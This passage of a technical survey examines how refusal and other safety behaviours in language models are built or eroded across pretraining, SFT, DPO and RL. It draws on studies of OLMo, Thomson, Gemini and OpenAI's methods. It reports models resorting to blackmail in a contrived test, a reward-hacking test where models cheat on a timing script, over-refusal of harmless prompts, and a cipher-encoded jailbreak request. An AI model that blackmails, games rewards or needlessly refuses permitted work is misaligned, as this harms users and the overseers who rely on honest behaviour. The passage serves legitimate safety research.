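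Other unwanted behaviors were much harder to repair than lost refusals. In answers to 100 sensitive questions, DPO on Dolci increased the number of made-up web links from 37 to 412. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer lowered the count only to 354. Filtering also failed to stop the model writing an odd genre of crude fan fiction. The team found many more examples of that genre in the SFT data, and editing the preference data can't remove what a model has already learned from SFT.

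### Filtering the SFT data

In a separate experiment, Rosser and Lee tested whether filtering works in the SFT stage itself (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, 2026). They took an Olmo 3 7B checkpoint from before post-training, trained it on about 25,000 examples from Ai2's SFT data, and looked at seven behaviors, including refusing harmful requests, using bold text, giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid.

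For each behavior, they scored the examples with a judge model, a probe and other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users their feelings or concerns were valid, yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say this any less often. Only refusal fell clearly more than it did after random removal.

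Two further tests support the conclusion that refusal came from specific examples. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, refusal didn't increase, but the other behaviors still appeared, some of them more weakly. Refusal came back when they added the examples most strongly linked to it to the coding data.

Their explanation is that SFT mostly brings out an assistant persona that the model already learned in earlier training, along with habits such as giving both sides of an argument. Almost any SFT data can do this, so no small set of examples is responsible. But SFT apparently has to teach refusal. This distinction doesn't explain everything, because the researchers think SFT also taught the model to validate feelings, and they couldn't remove that behavior by filtering the data.

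The experiment was a small-scale imitation of SFT that used 1% of the data and updated only a small set of added weights. Only 49% of its model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 98% for Ai2's model. The experiment measured whether the model refused, but didn't test jailbreaks or over-refusal.

Some safety also comes from SFT examples unrelated to refusal, as the Tülu 3 model trained without safety data showed. One possible reason is that models pick up traits from whichever model wrote their training answers. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (2026) traces two unwanted behaviors in Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the SFT answers. Removing every explicit refusal from the SFT data therefore might not remove all of SFT's contribution to safety.

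### What DPO leaves in place

In both stages, a fairly small part of the data had a large effect on refusal. The SFT examples taught the model to refuse, and the preference pairs then changed which requests it refused without removing its tendency to refuse. The clearest example is OLMo 2, which after DPO still refused to spread false information about a competitor but complied when the request included a word limit.

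Bhalla and colleagues found similar evidence inside their models. They took the refusal direction from each SFT checkpoint and added or subtracted it in later versions of the same model, using 200 prompts not used to compute it. After ordinary DPO, filtering or reward shaping, the old direction still controlled refusals much as before. It lost some of its effect only after training in which they had steered the chosen answers.

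This may be why such small repairs to the data worked. The model had already learned to refuse, so filtering only had to stop DPO from teaching exceptions. The same repair would probably do little for a model like Manacá-1B, which hadn't learned to refuse before DPO began.

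## Training order: what later stages do to earlier safety training

After SFT, a model can lose refusals because of bad preference pairs or because it trains on data unrelated to harmful requests. In the second case, how much it loses depends partly on what it learned beforehand. The most direct evidence comes from *Similar Models Learn Differently*, which followed several copies of one small model through identical SFT and DPO.

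### Six branches of one model

The researchers took OLMo-2-1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and split it into six branches. Each branch then trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen, from a different source:

- ordinary web text
- web text selected with a different quality filter
- writing about how AI models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and surveys of people's values
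- safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques and revisions of those drafts
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then went through the same post-training. SFT used 100,000 general examples, some of which taught refusal. DPO used 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the general preference dataset. The researchers ran both stages with three random seeds.

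They measured the damage as refusal erosion. For a test $b$, this is

$$E_b=R_b(\theta_{\text{SFT}})-R_b(\theta_{\text{later}})$$

Here $R_b$ is the share of the test's harmful prompts that a checkpoint refuses, $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ is the checkpoint after SFT, and $\theta_{\text{later}}$ is the checkpoint after DPO or RL. The final refusal rate alone would be misleading, since it can be high just because the rate was already high after SFT.

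The table shows averages over three sets of harmful prompts: AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe half of XSTest. It includes a comparison model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens before SFT.

| Last pretraining data | Refused after SFT (%) | Refused after DPO (%) | Erosion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 87.6 | 49.8 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5 | 57.3 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2 | 64.2 | 24.0 |

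After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability, so a developer testing them at that stage would have had no reason to prefer either. DPO then lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 8.2 points more than the safety branch's.

Both branches lost the fewest refusals on AdvBench, which consists of direct harmful requests, and the most on XSTest. On XSTest, refusals fell by 51.9 points for the web branch and 35.7 for the safety branch. XSTest's unsafe prompts closely resemble harmless ones, so training on general helpfulness may carry over to them more easily.

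The other four branches show that not all extra training text protects refusals. Filtered web text and math gave no protection. The writing about AI behavior contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, but it helped on two tests and hurt on the third. Memorized refusal phrases therefore probably don't explain the safety branch's advantage.

Educational text helped a lot on XSTest but little on AdvBench, and the educational-text branch's overall refusal rate after DPO was not statistically distinguishable from the safety branch's. With only three seeds, this doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it leaves open the possibility that something other than safety content can protect refusals.

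### Arithmetic training also removes refusals

UltraFeedback might contain pairs that favor harmful answers over refusals, as Ai2's preference datasets did. To test whether the effect was specific to DPO, the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO on an arithmetic task, rewarding the model only when it correctly found the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

The web and safety branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Training on a second task, combining given numbers to reach a target, reduced refusal by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch.

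The arithmetic data contained no harmful requests, so these losses cannot be traced to any individual training example, and filtering the data for harmful requests would have removed nothing.

GRPO also penalized the model for moving away from its SFT checkpoint, but that penalty applies only to the prompts used in training. It could keep answers to arithmetic problems close to the SFT checkpoint's while answers to harmful requests changed freely. DPO's frozen reference model likewise constrains the model only on training prompts.

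The difference between the branches also appeared with other preference data and another model. When the researchers replaced UltraFeedback with about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety branch's refusal rate fell 2.3 points less than the web branch's. On Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, the refusal rate fell 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The Pythia branches weren't as well matched after SFT, but the safety branch started with fewer refusals than the web branch and finished with more.

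### The safety text had to come last

The comparisons so far don't show whether the model needs to see the safety text last or just at some point in pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders.

| Order of the last pretraining data | AdvBench erosion | BeaverTails erosion | XSTest erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
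| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

When the safety text came first, most of its benefit had disappeared by the end of DPO. Another 500 million tokens of web text were apparently enough to undo it.

The safety text also helped less after more pretraining. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 504 billion, the safety text's advantage shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a lot of variation between seeds. At about 4 trillion tokens, the advantage was 0.5 points. Developers would probably need much more safety text to get the same protection in a fully trained model.

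The very large losses in the main experiment may be partly due to the model's small size and limited pretraining. The web branch that started from 4 trillion tokens still refused an average of about 85% of the harmful prompts after DPO. Because its refusal rate after SFT can't have exceeded 100%, it lost at most about 15 points, compared with 32.2 for the main web branch.

The safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, including needless refusals. The safety branch's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web branch's on OR-Bench's hard subset, which contains harmless prompts, and 11.3 points less on OR-Bench's harmful prompts. A classifier that judged whether the answers were harmful found at most a weak difference between the branches. In Pythia, however, the safety branch kept more refusals than the web branch without refusing more of the hard harmless prompts.

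We don't know why the safety text helped. DPO changed the weights of the two OLMo branches by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety branch wasn't simply harder to train. The researchers also compared the branches along a refusal direction inside the model but found no clear separation.

### Why training in sequence leaves a gap

The OLMo experiment changed the order of pretraining data but always ran SFT before DPO or RL. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, asked whether developers should run SFT and DPO as separate stages. They studied the two training losses rather than refusals, but their work offers an explanation for why a later stage damages the results of an earlier one.

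Suppose a developer cares about both losses and gives DPO a weight of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The gap between a model with weights $\theta$ and the best possible compromise is

$$G_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta')+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big]$$

A model with a single weight $w$ might have an SFT loss of $w^2$ and a DPO loss of $(w-1)^2$. If both matter equally, the best compromise is $w=0.5$, where the average loss is 0.25. A developer who trains with one loss until it stops improving and then does the same with the other will end at $w=0$ if SFT comes last or $w=1$ if DPO does, and the average loss at either point is 0.5. Training longer doesn't help, because the last stage only moves the weight closer to the optimum for that stage's loss.

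Fernando and colleagues prove that this can happen with the real SFT and DPO losses. For some datasets, the gap stays above a fixed amount however long each stage runs. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, and assumes a simplified language model that scores each answer as a weighted sum of fixed features. It shows only that such datasets exist, so developers can't use it to predict how large the gap will be on their own data.

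The obvious alternative is to compute both losses at every step and train on their weighted sum. This avoids the problem but is expensive, with up to 58% more running time in the experiments. The team proposes two cheaper methods that alternate between the losses:

- **ALRIGHT** chooses at random before each step. With probability $\lambda$ it makes a DPO update, and otherwise it makes an SFT update. On average, this is the same as training on the weighted sum.
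- **MAXRIGHT** checks how far each loss is from the best value it could reach alone, multiplies the two distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and updates whichever result is larger. The developer has to estimate the two best values beforehand. To save time, the method can recompute both losses only every few steps and rely on stored values in between.

For ALRIGHT, the gap after $T$ steps is provably at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. That expression is about 0.09 at 10,000 steps and 0.014 at a million, and with enough steps the gap can become as small as the developer likes.

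The team tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF for DPO and a set of instructions with GPT-4 answers for SFT. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the HH-RLHF test data.

| Method | More weight on SFT | Equal weight | More weight on DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Weighted sum of losses | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
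| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Joint training of any kind did far better than separate stages on this measure but made little difference to general knowledge. Fernando and colleagues say their methods consistently beat the alternatives on MMLU, but each method scored slightly below separate stages in one of the three settings.

HH-RLHF contains comparisons about both harmlessness and helpfulness, and the win rate doesn't separate them, so these results don't show that joint training preserves refusals. They do suggest that including safety examples in the later stages as well, as Meta did for Llama 3, is a simple remedy to try. The OLMo-2-1B experiment included safety examples only in SFT.

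### Harmlessness before or after helpfulness

Developers who run DPO more than once also have to choose the order of their preference data. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, in both orders. They did this for four pairs of objectives, two of which set harmlessness against helpfulness.

To measure how well the model retained an objective, they averaged the reward margin $\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]$ over held-out pairs, always using the original model as the reference. A positive margin means training made the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They also calculated the share of pairs with a positive margin.

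On HH-RLHF, harmlessness survived better than helpfulness:

- **Harmlessness first.** The harmlessness margin was 0.925 after the first stage and 0.707 after training on helpfulness, a loss of 23.6%. The share of harmlessness pairs with a positive margin fell from 67.0% to 61.4%.
- **Helpfulness first.** The helpfulness margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228 after training on harmlessness, a loss of 68.8%. The share of helpfulness pairs with a positive margin fell from 66.1% to 55.4%.

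In this experiment, the model that learned harmlessness first did better on both objectives. It finished with a harmlessness margin of 0.707 and a helpfulness margin of 0.283, compared with 0.609 and 0.228 for the model that learned harmlessness last. The differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they don't establish the best order. But they are a reason not to assume that safety training should always go last to keep later stages from eroding it.

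With the other safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, training on helpfulness raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9 instead of lowering it. Bhandari and colleagues point to the much stronger harmlessness signal in this dataset, which had produced a margin about 15 times as large as the one from HH-RLHF. In the reverse order, the average helpfulness margin doubled even though the share of positive margins fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. An average margin can therefore improve while the model gets worse on many individual pairs.

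The team also compared the direction of the second stage's updates with the direction that would have improved the first objective. The two were almost at right angles in every experiment, with cosine similarities between −0.007 and 0.028, so the second stage didn't seem to directly oppose the first, even when the first objective lost a lot of its margin. The arithmetic experiment is consistent with this, since solving math problems doesn't conflict with refusing harmful requests. But the measurements covered only the small set of added weights that the team trained, with a few checks per run.

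The team calculated the probabilities of fixed answers and never tested what the model would write, so none of these figures is a refusal rate. As Manacá-1B showed, a model can rank fixed answers correctly and still not refuse.

### Swapping DPO and RL

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO followed by GRPO with the reverse order, in both cases after SFT. It also tested SFT alone and SFT followed by just DPO or just GRPO. It measured opinions rather than refusals, using survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently.

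In the main experiment, the earlier stages used a balanced mix of the two groups' answers, and only the last stage favored one group. A model amplified this imbalance if, for example, 70% of the last stage's examples gave the Democratic answer and the model then gave that answer on more than 70% of the questions. All five training sequences led to amplification on questions covered in training. It was weakest when GRPO came last, after DPO, and much stronger when DPO came after GRPO.

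Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model very confident in one answer to each question. GRPO then samples nearly identical answers, so the model learns little from them. Meta kept SFT and DPO light in Llama 4 for a similar reason.

If refusals behave the same way, a model should keep more of them through RL when DPO comes first. Tülu 3 was trained in that order, and RL barely changed its safety scores. In the OLMo-2-1B experiment, RL came straight after SFT and lowered the web branch's refusal rate by 17 points. The two cases differ in too many other ways to confirm that DPO made the difference, and the OLMo researchers didn't test RL after DPO.

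In another experiment, the team tested how easily later training could remove a model's existing opinion. They used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings, then trained each copy again.

- **More SFT** brought every copy back to neutral when the new data was roughly balanced.
- **DPO** on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. Strongly partisan ones needed data that clearly favored the other side.
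- **Sequences that included GRPO** couldn't bring some copies back to neutral with any mix of data. The influence of the original SFT was strongest when DPO and then GRPO followed it.

By analogy, another round of SFT would overwrite refusals more easily than DPO or RL would, provided the new data directly contradicted them. The analogy doesn't cover refusals that disappear as a side effect of unrelated training, as happened in the OLMo experiment.

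In the opinion study, models with similar current opinions could also differ in how easily instructions changed their answers. The team told models that leaned Democratic to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Among models with two training stages, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 14% for those that had leaned Democratic from the start. As with the OLMo branches, testing the models' current behavior didn't reveal this effect of their training history.

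### Thomson: a recipe without a separate SFT stage

Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal and news information, responded to the risk of forgetting by dropping SFT as a separate stage. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how they built their larger model from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The work had three parts:

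1. They changed how the model answered politically contested questions, by editing its weights and then running DPO. They call the result Snowdon.
2. They continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, then averaged the new weights with the old ones to recover lost abilities.
3. They ran two stages of DPO followed by two stages of RL.

They left out SFT because they had found that it quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad mix of data. As further evidence, they cite a study from the same company, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026). *CapTrack* trained seven chat models on legal and medical data with SFT, DPO or both. SFT caused the most unwanted change, while DPO caused less and partly repaired the damage when it followed SFT. This overall finding averages refusals of harmful requests with many other abilities. SFT and DPO also used different data, so the objective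 may not explain the whole difference.

Thomson's recipe still contains some supervised training. The continued pretraining included instruction-style examples, and the DPO loss has an SFT term whose weight depends on the dataset $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)+\alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer, $|y|$, reduces the influence of length. The weight $\alpha_c$ is large for tasks with one correct answer or a strict format, and small or zero for refusals of malicious requests, because there are many good ways to refuse. Chen and colleagues say that the SFT term also counters likelihood displacement, so the small weight may leave refusals the least protected against displacement. Meta's loss for Llama 3 used the same weight for all data.

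The team ran a large set of automated safety tests on Snowdon, Thomson and the original model. The table shows the percentage of cases each model passed with reasoning turned on.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content and misuse (4,190 cases) | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Jailbreaks and hidden-prompt extraction (1,077 cases) | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| XSTest (450 cases) | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

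These scores come closer to measuring refusal than opinions or reward margins do, although a model can pass some cases without refusing. The judge was another language model, and the team didn't check its decisions against human ones.

The biggest loss came from changing the model's political answers, a stage that wasn't meant to affect safety. When building the DPO pairs for that stage, the team discarded synthetic answers that refused or avoided the question. Training on the remaining pairs could have taught the model to answer more harmful requests too, but the earlier weight edit may have caused some or all of the damage. On a smaller test of unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points, so a developer relying on that test would have missed most of the problem.

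Later training recovered most of the lost safety without a separate SFT stage. The team included safety data in the first of the final DPO stages to restore abilities that earlier steps had weakened. That data may have caused the recovery, but the published scores don't separate its effect from those of continued pretraining and RL. No version of Thomson with an SFT stage exists for comparison either.

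Thomson's starting model had already learned to refuse during Alibaba's post-training. The results support the idea that a developer can restore weakened refusals without another round of SFT, but they don't show that a base model could learn to refuse without SFT.

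## Gemini and OpenAI: leaving one stage out of a frontier recipe

Thomson Reuters left out SFT and relied on later stages. Google DeepMind did the reverse with its Gemini models, keeping SFT and leaving out all the stages that normally follow it. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that the resulting models scored much like the finished ones on safety tests. OpenAI kept every stage but put safety data into only some of them, and its experiments point to a larger role for RL.

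### Gemini without the stages after SFT

Google's researchers started with the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data, and stopped there. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as RL. The tests covered several kinds of behavior:

- **Refusals.** The team measured how often each model answered harmful prompts unsafely and how often it refused harmless prompts that looked harmful.
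- **Alignment dilemmas.** Each prompt gave the model a chance to do something wrong. A judge model decided whether it made the wrong choice and whether it seemed to know it was in a test.
- **Reward hacking.** The model had to speed up an algorithm, measured by a timing script that it couldn't edit. A judge model counted the runs in which it cheated.
- **Ordinary use.** Judge models looked for unwanted behavior in responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts, though the team warns that many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

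The team calls the two sets of scores "remarkably similar", which it hadn't expected. It concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined, and that SFT is therefore a good place to intervene. It doesn't extend this claim to other model families, and it says future versions of Gemini may differ.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One asked what counted as SFT. The term could mean only training on answers from outside datasets such as Alpaca, or it could mean all training with the SFT loss, including the context distillation Meta used for Llama 2. Another reader asked whether the SFT data was exactly the data used for the production models. The post doesn't describe what the data contained.

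A third reader asked how the models scored after pretraining alone. The post doesn't report those scores, so readers can't tell how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. The base models that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to more than half of WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. This suggests that much of a model's ability to refuse comes from SFT, but those models were older and smaller than Gemini.

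One reader objected that Google may simply be bad at safety RL, in which case the experiment would be only weak evidence about what RL can do in general. The same reader suggested that the alignment tests might miss the properties that RL changes.

The scores could also be similar because two opposite effects of RL cancelled out. In the OLMo-2-1B experiment, RL on arithmetic alone lowered one branch's refusal rate by 17 points. If some tasks in Gemini's RL weakened refusals and others restored them, the finished model could score about the same as the SFT model. Leaving out only the safety part of RL would then make Gemini less safe, even though leaving out all of RL did not.

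### Who wrote the SFT answers

SFT can transfer behavior that another model learned through RL. Suppose a company uses RL to make one model refuse reliably, has that model write refusals, and fine-tunes a new model on them. The new model's refusals then come partly from RL, even though it was never trained with RL itself. If Google made Gemini's SFT data this way, the experiment shows that the new models didn't need safety RL of their own, but Google may still have needed it to train the model that wrote the data.

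The team's next post, *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, gives evidence of how much the source of the training answers can matter. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, two traits also seen in models trained on Gemini's own SFT data. These traits didn't persist when the model was trained on the answers Ai2 had used for Olmo, which were written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

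A small part of the data was enough to transfer the blackmail. It appeared when Gemini's answers were used for only the 540 role-play prompts, and it disappeared when only those answers were replaced with Olmo's. Deleting the 540 prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail also became more common with just 89 of Gemini's answers to prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, chosen because either Gemini's answer or the one in the Olmo data was a refusal.

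Not every trait spread this way. The model's tendency to express negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong depended little on who had written the answers. The researchers didn't test whether refusals spread, but in *POROver*, training on GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts made a model much safer, which suggests that safe behavior can spread. The Gemini researchers note that a behavior is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher model has it, for example through RL.

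Safety may transfer less well between unrelated models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) tested several SFT safety datasets on reasoning models from different families. Datasets made with DeepSeek-based models worked poorly on Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture. Noisy or badly matched data sometimes made models less safe. The paper therefore argues for RL. SFT may be unusually effective for Gemini if Google can use one Gemini model to write the answers for another.

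There is also evidence that RL can outweigh what a model learned earlier. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, and the other on documents about AI systems behaving badly. Both then went through SFT and RL on math, coding and reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

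The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but they showed no consistent difference in more realistic chats and agent tasks. Scores on all but one of the chat tests improved during RL. The documents were articles and stories rather than example answers, so this wasn't a test of SFT. But the results are a reason to doubt that RL leaves safety-related behavior unchanged in every company's models.

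### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI had already compared safety training in SFT and in RL when Mu, Helyar and colleagues tried replacing most human safety labels with written rules (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). They wanted the model to give short refusals to requests for things like criminal advice, sympathetic refusals to people asking about self-harm, and full answers to harmless prompts.

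Each rule depends on simple yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. During RL, a weighted sum of these probabilities and similar features is added to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the team generated four answers to each training prompt. For a harmful request, these could be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. If $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the loss for that pair is

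$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one scores 1.5, the loss is 0.5, because it reaches zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. A laptop can fit the weights in minutes because there are so few. The team needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which it used to tune the grader's instructions.

#### Why human comparisons led to over-refusal

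As an alternative, the team trained a reward model on human safety comparisons. The first model trained with it refused every harmless prompt in the test set, even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training comparisons had a refusal among the low-rated answers, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

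The team fixed this by adding a refusal as a bad answer for every harmless prompt. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 99.8% of the new model's answers contained no forbidden content, compared with 96.0% for the model trained with rules and 69.3% for a model trained only to be helpful. But the new model still refused more harmless prompts than the rule-based model. In a test with human raters, it answered 84.7% of them, while the rule-based model answered 97.0%.

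DPO data can have the same gap, as it did when Cherednichenko and Klypa used only pairs that favored safe answers. A rule-based reward avoids the gap because RL scores the model's own new answers, including any needless refusals, whereas DPO's pairs are fixed in advance. The success of rule-based RL therefore doesn't show that DPO would do as well.

#### Safety data in one stage or both

Mu and colleagues also tested leaving the safety training out of SFT or RL. All four models in the table went through both stages, but those without the rule-based reward had only the helpfulness reward in RL. Figures are percentages, and higher is better.

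| Where the safety training was | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless prompts answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 84.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| SFT only | 89.2 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| RL only | 95.8 | 88.8 | 61.7 |
| Both stages | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |

The paper's appendix swaps the headings of the first two columns for these models, as its discussion of the results shows.

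Safety training in RL had the larger effect on safety, but by itself it made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Adding safety examples to SFT removed most of that over-refusal and improved the style of the refusals. The difference in safety between the last two rows is within the margin of error.

Lemofouet and colleagues concluded almost the opposite about Hausa, where SFT caused over-refusal and DPO reduced it. The difference may come from the data, since Mu and colleagues included ideal answers to harmless prompts in SFT.

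SFT looks much more important if we measure safety before RL. Right after SFT, 71.1% of the helpful-only model's answers were free of forbidden content, compared with 89.7% for the model with safety examples. RL with the helpfulness reward then raised the helpful-only model to 84.9% and left the other almost unchanged at 89.2%, shrinking the gap from nearly 19 points to about 4.

Mu and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness also made the model more polite, and that this made it safer. SFT had taught the model an ideal refusal style, but the same RL cut the share of refusals in that style from 56.2% to zero. Testing the model only right after SFT would not have revealed either change.

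The main weakness of the four-way comparison is that it used the same kind of grading as the training. The prompts were new, and the team converted the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no labels, but consistent grading mistakes could have affected both training and evaluation. This would tend to favor the models trained with the rule-based reward. Human ratings supported the main results on a larger model, but didn't cover these four models.

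### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024, OpenAI described how it had taught the same lesson to o1 and its other early reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains the method in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy along with each prompt, and have it write its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can see the policy filters the results.
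3. Remove the policy text from the prompts and use SFT to train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Use RL to improve its reasoning further, with a reward from a judge that can see the policy.

In one published example of the intended result, a user used a simple letter-substitution cipher to encode a request for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site, and told the model not to print the decoded message. The model decoded the request in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and refused.

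OpenAI tested what each stage contributes by comparing models trained with safety data in SFT only, RL only, both or neither. Its paper, *Deliberative Alignment*, concludes that SFT "provides a strong prior" and that RL then refines the model's reasoning about safety. The prior here is a starting tendency to consult the policy when a request might be harmful.

OpenAI also reports that o1 resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless XSTest prompts. That result supports the method as a whole, though o1 was also a different kind of model from GPT-4o. The comparison does little to separate the effects of SFT and RL.

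OpenAI's method partly avoids the problem with the Gemini experiment. The model that wrote the SFT answers had no safety training, so it couldn't pass on refusals learned from earlier safety RL. The policy text guided its answers, and the judge removed poor ones. This might explain why OpenAI found that RL added more. If Gemini's SFT answers came from a model that had already been through safety RL, they may have contained much of what a new round of RL would teach. Testing this would require training Gemini on answers from a helpful-only model and checking whether the gap between the SFT and production versions grew.

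### Safe completions

By August 2025, OpenAI had changed what it wanted the two stages to teach. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model to decide between complying and refusing makes it depend too much on the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave a user technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

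Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead. For example, a model can give general information about a risky subject without enough detail to help someone cause harm. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.

The SFT stage works much as in deliberative alignment, but the examples now teach three kinds of response:

- **Direct answer.** The model fully answers a harmless request.
- **Safe completion.** It gives general information but leaves out the dangerous details.
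- **Refusal with redirection.** It declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

In the RL stage, one score measures how safe the answer is and another measures how helpful it is. Both range from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\times s$$

An answer can get a high helpfulness score $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it seriously violates it, and between 0 and 1 for minor violations.

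Suppose someone asks what methods car thieves use. A detailed guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward would be 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the policy.

Rule-based rewards added scores together, so a very helpful answer could in principle make up for a safety violation. The new reward multiplies the scores, which prevents this when the safety score is 0. The earlier rules also treated a short apology with nothing else as the ideal response to many harmful requests, but such a response receives a low score under the new reward.

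#### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a recipe like that of o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. The team also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used another model to grade the answers. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety changed little on prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, although it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity.

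On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of the model's answers judged safe rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a response with useful alternatives a 3. The gain mainly shows that the model stopped giving bare refusals, as intended.

The human evaluation is more independent because the raters didn't see OpenAI's policy. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts, some of them harmless, about illegal activity. The table gives percentages, and the remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

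| Comparison | Model | Answers rated safe | Rated more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| | Safe-completion training | 90 | 53 |
| Production | o3 | 85 | 32 |
| | GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training also reduced the number of answers in the lowest safety category by a third. When raters considered safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion model much more often.

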